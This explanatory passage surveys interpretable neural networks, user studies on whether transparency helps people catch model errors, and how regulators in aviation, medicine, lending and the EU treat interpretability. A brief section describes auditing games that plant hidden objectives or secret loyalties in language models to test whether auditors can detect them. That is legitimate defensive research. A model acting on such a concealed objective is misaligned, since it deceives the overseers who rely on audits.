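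Ordinary testing would have missed this fault. Asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so the asthma rule made the model's predictions more accurate there. This is a strong argument for inspecting a model's rules as well as testing it.

The asthma rule is one case, and case reports can't show how often reviewers miss such faults. Doctors noticed it because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They could easily have missed a misleading curve for a blood test about which nobody had firm expectations. People also report the faults they find, so if the pneumonia model had ten faults and reviewers caught two, the literature would include only those two. To measure the miss rate, someone has to plant faults in a model and count how many the reviewers find.

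### Concept bottlenecks

Additive models work when each input already means something. A single pixel doesn't, so designers who work with images put the meaning further inside the network. A concept bottleneck model computes its answer in two steps:

c = g(x), then y = f(c)

Here g is an ordinary image network that turns the image x into scores c for concepts people have named, and f predicts the answer from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One of their models scored knee x-rays for signs of arthritis, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, then used those scores to predict how severe the arthritis was.

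If f is a weighted sum, a doctor can read it completely. The doctor can also overrule a concept, for example by setting "bone spur" to zero, and see how the grade changes. But nobody can read how g computed the value for "bone spur". Most of the computation happens in g, so most of the network remains opaque.

The effect on accuracy depended on the task. For knees, the bottleneck model's typical error was 0.42 of a grade, slightly lower than the 0.44 of a comparable network without concepts. The ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of photographs of 200 bird species. The bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% when Koh and colleagues trained g and f together, and about 24% when they trained f separately on the correct concepts.

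Training the two steps together recovered most of the lost accuracy on birds, but it may have done so by making the concept scores less interpretable. When g and f adapt to each other, g can encode information in a concept's score that is unrelated to the concept. Researchers call this concept leakage.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues used handwritten digits to show that a concept bottleneck can pass on information beyond its named concepts. Their model had to decide whether a digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "this is a 4" and "this is a 5". They then left all the 4s and 5s out of the task, so the correct value of both concepts was "no" for every image. A model that received only those values would have been right about half the time, but theirs did clearly better.

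It could do so because the concept scores were probabilities. A 9 looks a little like a 4, so it might score 0.04 on "this is a 4", while a 0 might score 0.001. Both round to "no", but f can learn that 0.04 usually means a 9, an odd number. Someone reading the model would think the decision was based on whether the digit is a 4, and would misunderstand what the score stood for. Overruling the score would also be risky, because a doctor who changed 0.04 to zero, thinking it was noise, would erase information the model was relying on.

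The simplest fix is to round every concept to yes or no before passing it to f. This removes the small differences through which information leaks, but it also removes useful uncertainty, since a 60% chance of a bone spur should not count the same as a 99% chance. Training f on the correct concepts, as in the less accurate bird model, prevents g and f from jointly learning a hidden code.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez took a different approach in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), adding a separate channel for whatever the list of concepts leaves out. They reasoned that leakage happens largely because that list is incomplete. With the extra channel, the named concepts can keep their meanings, but a reviewer has to accept that part of each decision comes from unnamed information.

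### Comparing with stored examples

Prototype networks explain a decision by pointing to similar cases. Rudin's group developed the best-known design in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019). The network stores small patches from training images, about ten for each class. For a new image, it finds the patch closest to each stored one and turns the distance d into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

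With ε set to 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The network then scores each class with a weighted sum of its similarities. A user might learn that the network chose a bird species because the head resembles one training photograph and the wing resembles another.

People can read the stored images, the similarities and the final sum. The distances behind the similarities are harder to interpret, because the network measures them between lists of numbers produced by an ordinary image network. Two patches can be close for reasons that no person would guess. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues made barely visible changes to an image that caused the network to match a prototype to an unrelated part of the picture.

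The design was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate on birds than the opaque networks it started from. Rudin and others later adapted it to mammograms. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) built a network that compares the edge of a breast lesion with stored examples of smooth, blurred and spiky edges, then estimates whether the lesion is malignant. Radiologists marked the relevant pixels on a small number of images, and training penalized the network for relying on other pixels. The network was at least as accurate as opaque networks trained on the same images. A similar penalty might also discourage a network from relying on a word like "portable", if someone marks the images carefully.

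For images, the evidence partly supports Rudin's claim that designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. Accuracy losses range from zero to a few percentage points, but all these networks still use an opaque network to process the image first.

### Nineteen neurons steering a car

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues applied the same approach to driving in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020). Their controller keeps a car in its lane with 19 neurons and 253 connections, in a layout inspired by the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Twelve neurons receive the input, six combine it, and one sets the steering.

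These neurons change continuously over time. In simplified form, a neuron's value x follows

dx/dt = −(1/τ + s)·x + s·A

where s is the strength of the incoming signal and τ and A are fixed by training. With τ = 1 and A = 1, a signal of 1 moves x toward 0.5, and a signal of 9 moves it toward 0.9 about five times as fast. A strong signal therefore changes both where the neuron settles and how quickly it gets there, which lets a few neurons handle timing that would otherwise need many more.

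The researchers trained the controller on recordings of people driving and tested it on a real car. It held the lane well and was more robust to noise added to the camera images than much larger networks were. Because the controller had so few neurons, the researchers could plot each one's activity along the road and see how it contributed to the steering.

However, the 19 neurons receive only 32 numbers, which a convolutional network produces by scanning the camera image for patterns. That network contains nearly all of the system's roughly 75,000 trained parameters. If it misclassifies a shadow as the edge of the road, the readable part will steer by the shadow, and inspecting its 253 connections will not reveal the error.

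Lechner and colleagues examined the front end with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. The maps suggested that their network relied mainly on the road itself, while some of the larger networks relied more on the roadside. Rudin illustrates the weakness of such maps with a photograph of a dog. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same because they show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them.

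The missing names also make safety harder to prove. The control envelope for braking works because engineers can measure the gap and the speed and write them into a specification, but nobody can write a safety rule about the 17th of 32 unnamed numbers. A proof about the 19 neurons would be far more useful if the front end output the car's position in the lane and the curve of the road, although engineers would still have to measure how often those outputs were wrong.

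The test shows that a tiny controller can steer a car on the roads where the researchers tried it. But lane keeping is only one part of driving, and the test does not establish a safety record.

### Language models sold as interpretable

Guide Labs, an American start-up, has built a concept bottleneck into a language model of 8 billion parameters. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company calls it the first interpretable model that can trace any token it produces to the input, to concepts people understand and to its training data. In June 2026, Plant and Guo's *Introducing Clarity* announced a product based on the model. The product was available by invitation as a research preview.

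Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. Just before the model chooses a token, it splits its internal state into three parts, so that the score of each possible token is an exact sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Guide Labs fixed the library of named concepts before training, and an annotation program marked which ones appear in each stretch of the training text. The model learned three times as many unnamed concepts on its own. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one token. The remainder is whatever the concepts don't capture. Ismail and colleagues tried removing it but kept it because the model's abilities suffered too much.

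The sum is exact, so people can read this last step completely, but not how the 8-billion-parameter transformer underneath decides which concepts are active. In this respect the model resembles the knee x-ray model, at a much larger scale.

Ismail and colleagues report a "concept contribution" of 88%, rising to 89% after the model was trained to follow instructions. This headline measure counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. If named concepts contributed 1 point to a token's score, unnamed concepts 6 and the remainder 1, the concept contribution would be 7/8, or about 88%, although named concepts supplied only an eighth of the total.

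They also tried to prevent leakage by penalizing overlap between named and unnamed concepts. Their measure of this overlap fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the second stage of training, but rose to 2.86 after instruction training, which produced the version people chat with.

The table compares average scores on standard tests, in percent, with those of other open models of similar size.

| Model | Base model, seven tests | After instruction training, six tests |
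|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models date from 2023 to 2025 and used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so the gaps don't measure how much interpretability lowers performance. Pairs of smaller models, trained with and without the concept layer, are better evidence. Ismail and colleagues found only a small difference between the two in how they improve with more computation. They did not compare the 8-billion-parameter model with an otherwise identical model without the concept layer.

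Guide Labs makes its strongest safety claim in a blog post, *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), which proposes to audit a harmful output by finding the concepts and training documents behind it, and then to fix it by suppressing those concepts. In the technical paper, Ismail and colleagues are more cautious about the documents. They describe a search for training passages that resemble the output, but do not claim that it measures which passages caused the output at this scale.

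Their figures on steering, which means turning a concept up or down by hand, are mixed. A language model graded the results from 0 to 2 on the strength of the concept and the quality of the writing. In the first version, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however far the researchers turned them up. Extra training raised the combined score from 1.02 to 1.15, but asking for the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16 on the first version. These tests measured adding a concept, while the safety claim depends on removing one.

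Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, independently tested Steerling-8B on 400 descriptions of patients or messages from them, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model caught 51 of the hazards. The researchers then changed the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard and compared the effect with that of changing random concepts. The results on the physician-written cases were as follows.

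| Concepts set to zero | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Chosen at random | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The difference between the two rows was well within chance, so changing the concepts that looked relevant did no more good than changing arbitrary ones. Both kinds of change harmed a larger share of the cases they could harm than they helped of the cases they could help. Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of the concept activations were below 0.01, and suggest that the named concepts contribute too little to the output for such changes to work.

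That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to correct a medical model through its concepts, but the test has limits. Basu and colleagues describe the concept library as medical, but Guide Labs built it from general text, so it may lack concepts that triage needs. Basu and colleagues also classified the answers by keyword search, which can miss a correct warning phrased in unexpected words. Most importantly, Steerling-8B barely distinguished hazards from harmless cases, raising an alarm for 35% of the former and 30% of the latter, so there was little sound judgement for steering to restore. Repeating the experiment on a task the model does well would show whether the fault lies in the concepts or in the model's medical knowledge.

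## Experiments on whether transparency helps people catch errors

Doctors caught the asthma rule because they could read it, but one case can't show whether people generally make better decisions with a readable model than with an opaque one. Researchers test this by giving different groups the same model, letting only some of them see how it works, and comparing their decisions.

The results may depend on who is checking the model. A developer can spend days looking for faults in it. An auditor decides whether an organisation should use it. An operator, such as a doctor or a loan officer, decides whether to act on one output at a time. Most of the experiments put people in the operator's position.

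### A visible model of apartment prices

The best-known experiments used a linear model rather than a neural network. A linear model is a weighted sum of its inputs and is among the easiest models to read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from such a model.

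In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people recruited online to five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model with either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and saw either its predictions alone or its weights as well. The four groups saw identical predictions for all but one of the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

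After ten practice rounds, participants priced 12 more apartments. Each time, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

People who could see the two-input model's weights were clearly the best at guessing their model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box followed theirs. People with a model were more accurate than people without one, and on average they would have been even more accurate if they had copied its predictions.

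The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a serious mistake. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by $700,000. People who could see the weights, including the one that caused the error, corrected this prediction less than people who could not. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who could see the weights also made less accurate estimates than those who could not, and people without any model were the most accurate. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States, gave much the same results.

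### Information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, in which people busy with the model's numbers fail to notice that the apartment is odd. They also suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. Participants could see their guesses of the model's prediction while making their own estimates. Those who could see the weights guessed the prediction accurately, so they started from a number that was far too high. The others apparently assumed that the model would adjust for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and started from a better number.

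In a third experiment, 1,000 people priced all 12 apartments before seeing any model, and visible weights did no measurable harm. A fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-input model, dropped the guessing step, so participants had no guess to anchor on. People who saw the weights still corrected the model less. Half of the participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This group corrected the model more, and visible weights made no significant difference within it.

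Anchoring on a guess therefore can't be the whole explanation. Overload fits the results better, although two weights are not much information to take in. People may also accept a prediction more readily once they have seen a simple rule behind it, as the researchers had suggested before the first experiment. A warning about the layout would counter either effect. The researchers suggest that decision aids flag unusual cases, ask for the user's own estimate first and hide the weights until the user asks for them.

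The researchers used the model's bathroom weight to work out which apartments would fool it, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. But seeing the same weight seems to have hindered the people who took the test.

### Operators who get wrong advice

A useful explanation should make an operator less likely to trust a model too much or too little. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) define over-reliance as moving toward the model's estimate when one's own was at least as good, and under-reliance as not doing so when the model's was better.

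Concept bottleneck networks, which base each answer on a few named concepts, have had some success. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 363 people to classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent. One group worked alone, a second saw the network's answer, and a third also saw which of six concepts, such as "time pressure", the network had detected. A fourth could change the concepts and see how the answer changed. Each person judged ten emails, two of which the network had misclassified.

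On the emails that the network got wrong, people who saw the concepts but could not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the verdict. This is direct evidence that a partly readable network can help operators catch its errors, but it is fairly thin because each person saw only two such emails and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). Over all ten emails, the three groups with a network scored 81%, 83% and 83%, with no statistically significant difference between them.

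A second study with 342 people used photographs of two kinds of sparrow. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that concepts help only if people find the task difficult, can easily recognise the concepts and try changing them. Participants chose whether to change any concepts, so those who did may have done better partly because they were more careful.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed the clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest x-rays and asked for the cause. Some of the AI predictions shown with the cases came from deliberately biased models, and half of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the image. Without any AI, the clinicians were right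 73% of the time. Biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference well within chance.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the highlights clearly showed the biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These were post-hoc explanations, so the trial doesn't test an interpretable network, but it does show that clinicians can see evidence of a fault and still not act on it.

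*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations of an AI's advice. The table compares the three experiments on cases where the AI was wrong or biased. Only the difference for emails is statistically significant.

| What people saw besides the AI's answer | Right without it | Right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts (emails) | 55% | 68% |
| Highlighted parts of x-rays (biased models) | 62% | 64% |
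| Written explanations | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The written explanations did raise acceptance of correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, these changes together would make people about 3 percentage points more accurate overall but no better at catching its mistakes. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation makes a system safer.

### Clinicians who react differently

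An average can also hide large differences between people. Nicolson and colleagues gave ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, a prototype network that estimates fetal age from an ultrasound image and shows similar stored images as its explanation. Each clinician judged 65 images, first alone, then with the network's estimates, and finally with the explanations as well.

The clinicians' typical error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates and to 14.3 with the explanations. The second improvement was not significant, and since everyone went through the stages in the same order, practice could account for it. Six clinicians improved when they got the explanations, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, one by 4.6 days. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would benefit.

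The network alone had an error of 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better to copy it. Some found the explanations off-putting. One reported losing interest in the algorithm's output, and another was confused by comparisons between images taken from different positions. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that sonographers, who normally work from measurements and landmarks, had to work to follow an unfamiliar way of reasoning, but they did not measure this effort.

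Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, found something similar with concept bottlenecks. They had 104 lay people play blackjack with advice from a network that displays the concepts it detects, such as the total of the player's cards. Seeing the concepts brought people's choices closer to the network's but did not make them significantly more accurate, and people sometimes trusted the network when they shouldn't have. Only 23 of the 52 people who could correct a concept did. Twelve dermatology clinicians also used such a network to judge skin lesions, but all of them saw the concepts, so there was no comparison group to test whether the concepts helped.

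Reviews of medical studies are just as mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* lists 13 studies of explanations and performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it reviewed as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding heat maps raised this to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant. By contrast, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

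Most of these explanations were post-hoc, and they varied in quality. The reviews are therefore better evidence about explanations in current medical software than about fully interpretable networks.

### Developers looking for planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Six had an additive model, and the other five had an opaque model with SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

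The researchers had tampered with the data in four ways. For a tenth of the high earners, they changed the recorded age to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Four of the 11 data scientists noticed this. Three noticed that the data recorded education twice, three questioned the arbitrary bands for working hours, and one saw that three labels for federal employees meant the same thing. In total, they made 11 of a possible 44 detections, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

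Participants did better on two questions that depended more on general judgement. Ten doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model.

The spike at 38 was easy to see, but some people explained it away. One user of the additive model said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. Kaur and colleagues' study shows that professionals can miss most of the faults in a readable model. It can't show whether the tools helped, because no group worked without either tool.

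Developers have had more success with narrower tasks, such as repairing a bias when the possible causes are limited to a list of named concepts. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a concept-based network whose training data contained misleading combinations of concepts. Such a network might learn to recognise dogs partly by the beds they lie on and then fail on dogs outdoors. Participants looked at sample images and predictions, then chose which concepts to delete from the network's readable part. Their choices improved the network more than random deletions did, and almost as much as retraining it on the new kind of data. Furby and colleagues also report that a later study repeated the experiment.

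*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a real fault of this kind, which inspection revealed in a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The model treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. That may be accurate in the hospital that supplied the data, but it could mislead doctors in hospitals where priests also visit patients who aren't near death.

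### Auditors deciding whether to approve

Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists and asked them to rate whether the income model was ready for deployment, a task closer to an auditor's decision. Half of them saw charts in which the researchers had swapped the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to matter most.

People who saw scrambled charts had less confidence in the model. Users of the additive model were more sceptical than users of SHAP. They also read their charts more accurately and with less effort, which supports the case for readable models over post-hoc explanations. But the scrambled charts did not significantly change the deployment ratings. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably, and many relied on intuition or on the mere existence of the charts. Hardly anyone could accurately explain the scores on the charts. People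 with more experience of machine learning, and people who read the charts more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model.

Auditing games are a more demanding test, in which researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and measure how much a tool helps an auditor uncover it (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026). Marks and colleagues ran one with human auditors in 2025. Three teams with access to a language model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a fourth that could only converse with the model did not. The successful teams could search the training data as well as the model's internals, so the result doesn't show how much reading the network helped.

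The largest such test, *AuditBench* (2026), has an AI agent audit 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model a wide variety of prompts. All the models were opaque and could be only partly interpreted with these tools. Nobody knows whether success with planted behaviours carries over to faults that arise naturally.

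An auditor who reads an extracted circuit can also miss the model's errors, because the circuit doesn't always reproduce them. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) checked whether circuits make the same mistakes as the language models they come from. The circuits found by hand, and most of those found automatically, kept most of the model's correct behaviour but often lost its errors.

No published experiment appears to have given human auditors a completely readable neural network, or a fully traced circuit, and counted the faults they found and missed.

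### Do these results apply to trained inspectors?

The participants were paid a flat $2.50 to price apartments, so they had little reason to think hard about an unusual number of bathrooms. They had never seen the model before, they were not looking for faults, and missing one would have harmed nobody. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that experts, or people working in medicine or the courts, might behave differently.

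Some evidence suggests that experienced people are less likely to accept an AI's output uncritically. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, in which lay people were more inclined to follow an AI's explained advice uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. The experienced data scientists in Kaur's survey were also harder to satisfy.

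But expertise does not reliably protect people from wrong AI advice. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites research in which experts rated an AI's advice as worse than non-experts did, yet made about as many errors when the advice was wrong. Biased predictions also misled the clinicians in Jabbour's trial, who were working in their own field. The objection therefore fails for operators, because these studies tested the kind of people who would use such systems.

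The case for transparency is much stronger for developers and auditors. The sonographers spent about 20 seconds on each image, while the researchers who read the circuits in OpenAI's sparse models spent about a day on each circuit. The researchers could also test what they read, and they confirmed by testing that long lists would confuse the bracket-counting circuit. An inspector who has that much time and is told to look for faults works under very different conditions from someone who glances at a list of weights before giving a price.

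*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) concludes from experiments like these that verification is a more reliable basis for deployment than explanation. Part of its evidence is the 9.1-point drop with explanations in Jabbour's trial. That result can't show that explanations do harm, because the drop without them was 11.3 points. Reading a model can help with verification by suggesting which property to check. Someone who reads that each bathroom adds $350,000 knows to check the model's predictions for apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

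A direct test of inspectors would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant faults in several networks, leave others sound, and give two groups of trained inspectors the same time and testing tools, but let only one group read the networks. The researchers would then count the faults each group missed and the sound networks it rejected.

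## What regulators and assurance standards accept as evidence

As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act, the main American rules for medical devices and bank loans, and the aviation agencies' plans for machine learning mostly call for test results, documentation and information that users can act on. None of them requires a fully interpretable network. Interpretability can still help an applicant, and in a few cases it may exempt a system from the strictest rules.

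### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess whether people can repay a loan, or serve as safety components in certain products. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

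Article 13 of the EU AI Act will require developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Developers must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must include information that helps explain the system's output only "where applicable".

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, which affected the clinicians in Jabbour's trial. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what might help people interpret the output.

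An opaque network could probably meet both articles if its developer documented how often it errs and for whom, and if staff could interpret and overrule its results. The other evidence mostly concerns behaviour and process. Developers have to test a system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, show appropriate accuracy and robustness, and document the system's general logic. They carry out the assessment themselves for most stand-alone systems. Fully interpreting the network would make the documentation easier to write and check, but it would not replace the tests.

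Readability could matter more to whether the Act applies. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude systems based on rules defined only by people. A network whose weights an engineer wrote from a known rule arguably falls outside the Act. If training had produced the same weights, the network would be just as readable but would probably fall inside it. It is less clear whether the Act would apply if a language model had written them.

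### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts have agreed on principles for medical devices that use machine learning. FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* defines transparency as communicating a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", logic. Logic here means information about how the device reached a result, and explainability is how well a person can understand that information. A manufacturer can therefore be fairly transparent about a device even if nobody understands its inner workings.

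The principles describe good practice and are not binding. FDA considers it valuable to share a model's logic when that logic is available and easily understood, because this helps people assess the output critically. In January 2025, FDA published non-binding draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for devices that use AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the draft as asking manufacturers to help people other than the end users understand a device's architecture and logic.

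Neither document offers a shorter review to a manufacturer with a readable network. Most AI devices reach the American market through a procedure in which the manufacturer shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA looks mainly at the device's purpose, technology and performance.

Reading a model could still improve what the manufacturer discloses. The principles recommend telling users about known biases, failure modes and patients poorly represented in the data. Someone who had read the additive pneumonia model could warn that it underestimates the danger to asthma patients who do not get intensive care.

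American law also has one rule that comes close to rewarding readability. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software does not analyze medical images or signals.

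An additive model that works from a patient's records would therefore have a better claim to the exemption than an opaque network. A network that analyzes mammograms could not qualify, however interpretable it was. But the condition is that a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation, which may not require tracing every neuron. A complete explanation of the network that took a specialist a day to follow would not help a doctor who has a few minutes.

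### Aircraft

A readable network could help most in aviation, because DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, depends on traceability. Under this standard, which American and European authorities both recognise, engineers write down what the software must do and link each requirement to the code that implements it. They also link the code back to the requirements, since code that serves no requirement may do something nobody intended. Its supplement DO-333 lets engineers replace some tests with formal proofs, so aviation authorities already accept proof as evidence about ordinary software.

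A trained network breaks this chain. Its code only multiplies, adds and applies functions such as ReLU, and the same few lines compute every neuron. A few tests can therefore exercise all of the code but reveal little about the network's behaviour, which depends on the weights. In a collision-avoidance network such as ACAS Xu, nobody can point to the weights that stop it from choosing "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead.

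The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to fill the gap with "learning assurance", which consists of evidence about the training data, the training process and the conditions in which the network is meant to work. EASA's guidance treats explainability separately, and distinguishes explanations for engineers and accident investigators from explanations for the people operating the system. Reading the weights would mainly help the engineers and investigators, since a pilot needs a much shorter explanation.

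In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA listed explainability alongside intended function, data, expected performance, human oversight, cybersecurity and several other kinds of evidence. The amount of evidence should depend on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system. An applicant with a readable network would have good evidence of explainability, and perhaps of expected performance, but would still have to supply the rest.

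EASA lets applicants choose their methods, so they can use formal verification. In 2023 it published a study with Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment manufacturer, on using formal methods for learning assurance. Their example was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical part will last, and the properties they wanted to prove included stability under small changes to the inputs.

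Much of this is still a proposal. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes a first set of technical guidance for systems that assist people or work with them in a team. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect that guidance to existing rules for each part of aviation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out a plan but no criteria for approving a particular network. It separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. This distinction also matters for interpretability, because even a complete interpretation of a network describes only the weights it was based on. If the network adjusts its weights after every flight, someone has to keep checking that the interpretation still holds.

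Constructing a network's weights instead of training them could restore traceability. In Gross's recipe for writing rules as ReLUs, each switch implements one condition, so an engineer could trace every requirement to its neurons and every neuron back to a requirement. But the engineer can also write such a rule as ordinary code, for which DO-178C already provides an accepted route to certification.

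### Loans

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, American lenders must give applicants they turn down the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Telling an applicant "you did not reach the required score" is not enough. The reasons must be factors the lender actually used, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can just list "length of employment".

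The official commentary on the regulation suggests ways to choose the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. In an invented additive model, the comparison might look like this:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 4 | 15 | 11 |
| Existing debt | 10 | 18 | 8 |
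| Income | 20 | 25 | 5 |

The lender can read the reasons from the table, with length of employment first. An opaque network has no table of points, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a post-hoc method, and two methods may produce different lists of reasons.

When factors interact, even a complete reading of a network may not settle how much each one contributed. Suppose a network subtracts 20 points only if an applicant has both a low income and high debt. Changing either one would restore all 20 points. A reader can see what the network did, but the weights do not show how to divide the 20 points between income and debt, so an accurate explanation would list both.

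In Europe, a complete technical account can fall short of the legal duty to explain an automated decision. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would suffice, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. A list of a network's weights with a full trace of its computation would fail for the same reason, unless someone turned it into an explanation she could follow.

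Banks also have to manage the risk that their models are wrong. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other bank regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and asks them to do three things when they validate a model:

1. assess whether its design makes sense, which the guidance calls conceptual soundness
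2. compare its outputs with what happened in the real world
3. keep monitoring it as customers and markets change

Interpretability falls under the first of these. When a bank can't practically evaluate the theory behind a model, the Federal Reserve suggests that it might use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others. Interpretability therefore counts as some evidence, but a bank can use comparison instead. The regulators also treat complexity as a source of risk, so a small readable model should need less scrutiny than a large opaque one with the same role.

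The new guidance puts little pressure on banks to choose readable models. It does not set enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the regulators also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

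The guidance does not count fixed, rule-based software as a model if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it. A network written from a plain lending rule might therefore fall outside the guidance, as it might fall outside the AI Act. The bank would still have to tell applicants why it refused them.

### Where a complete reading enters a safety case

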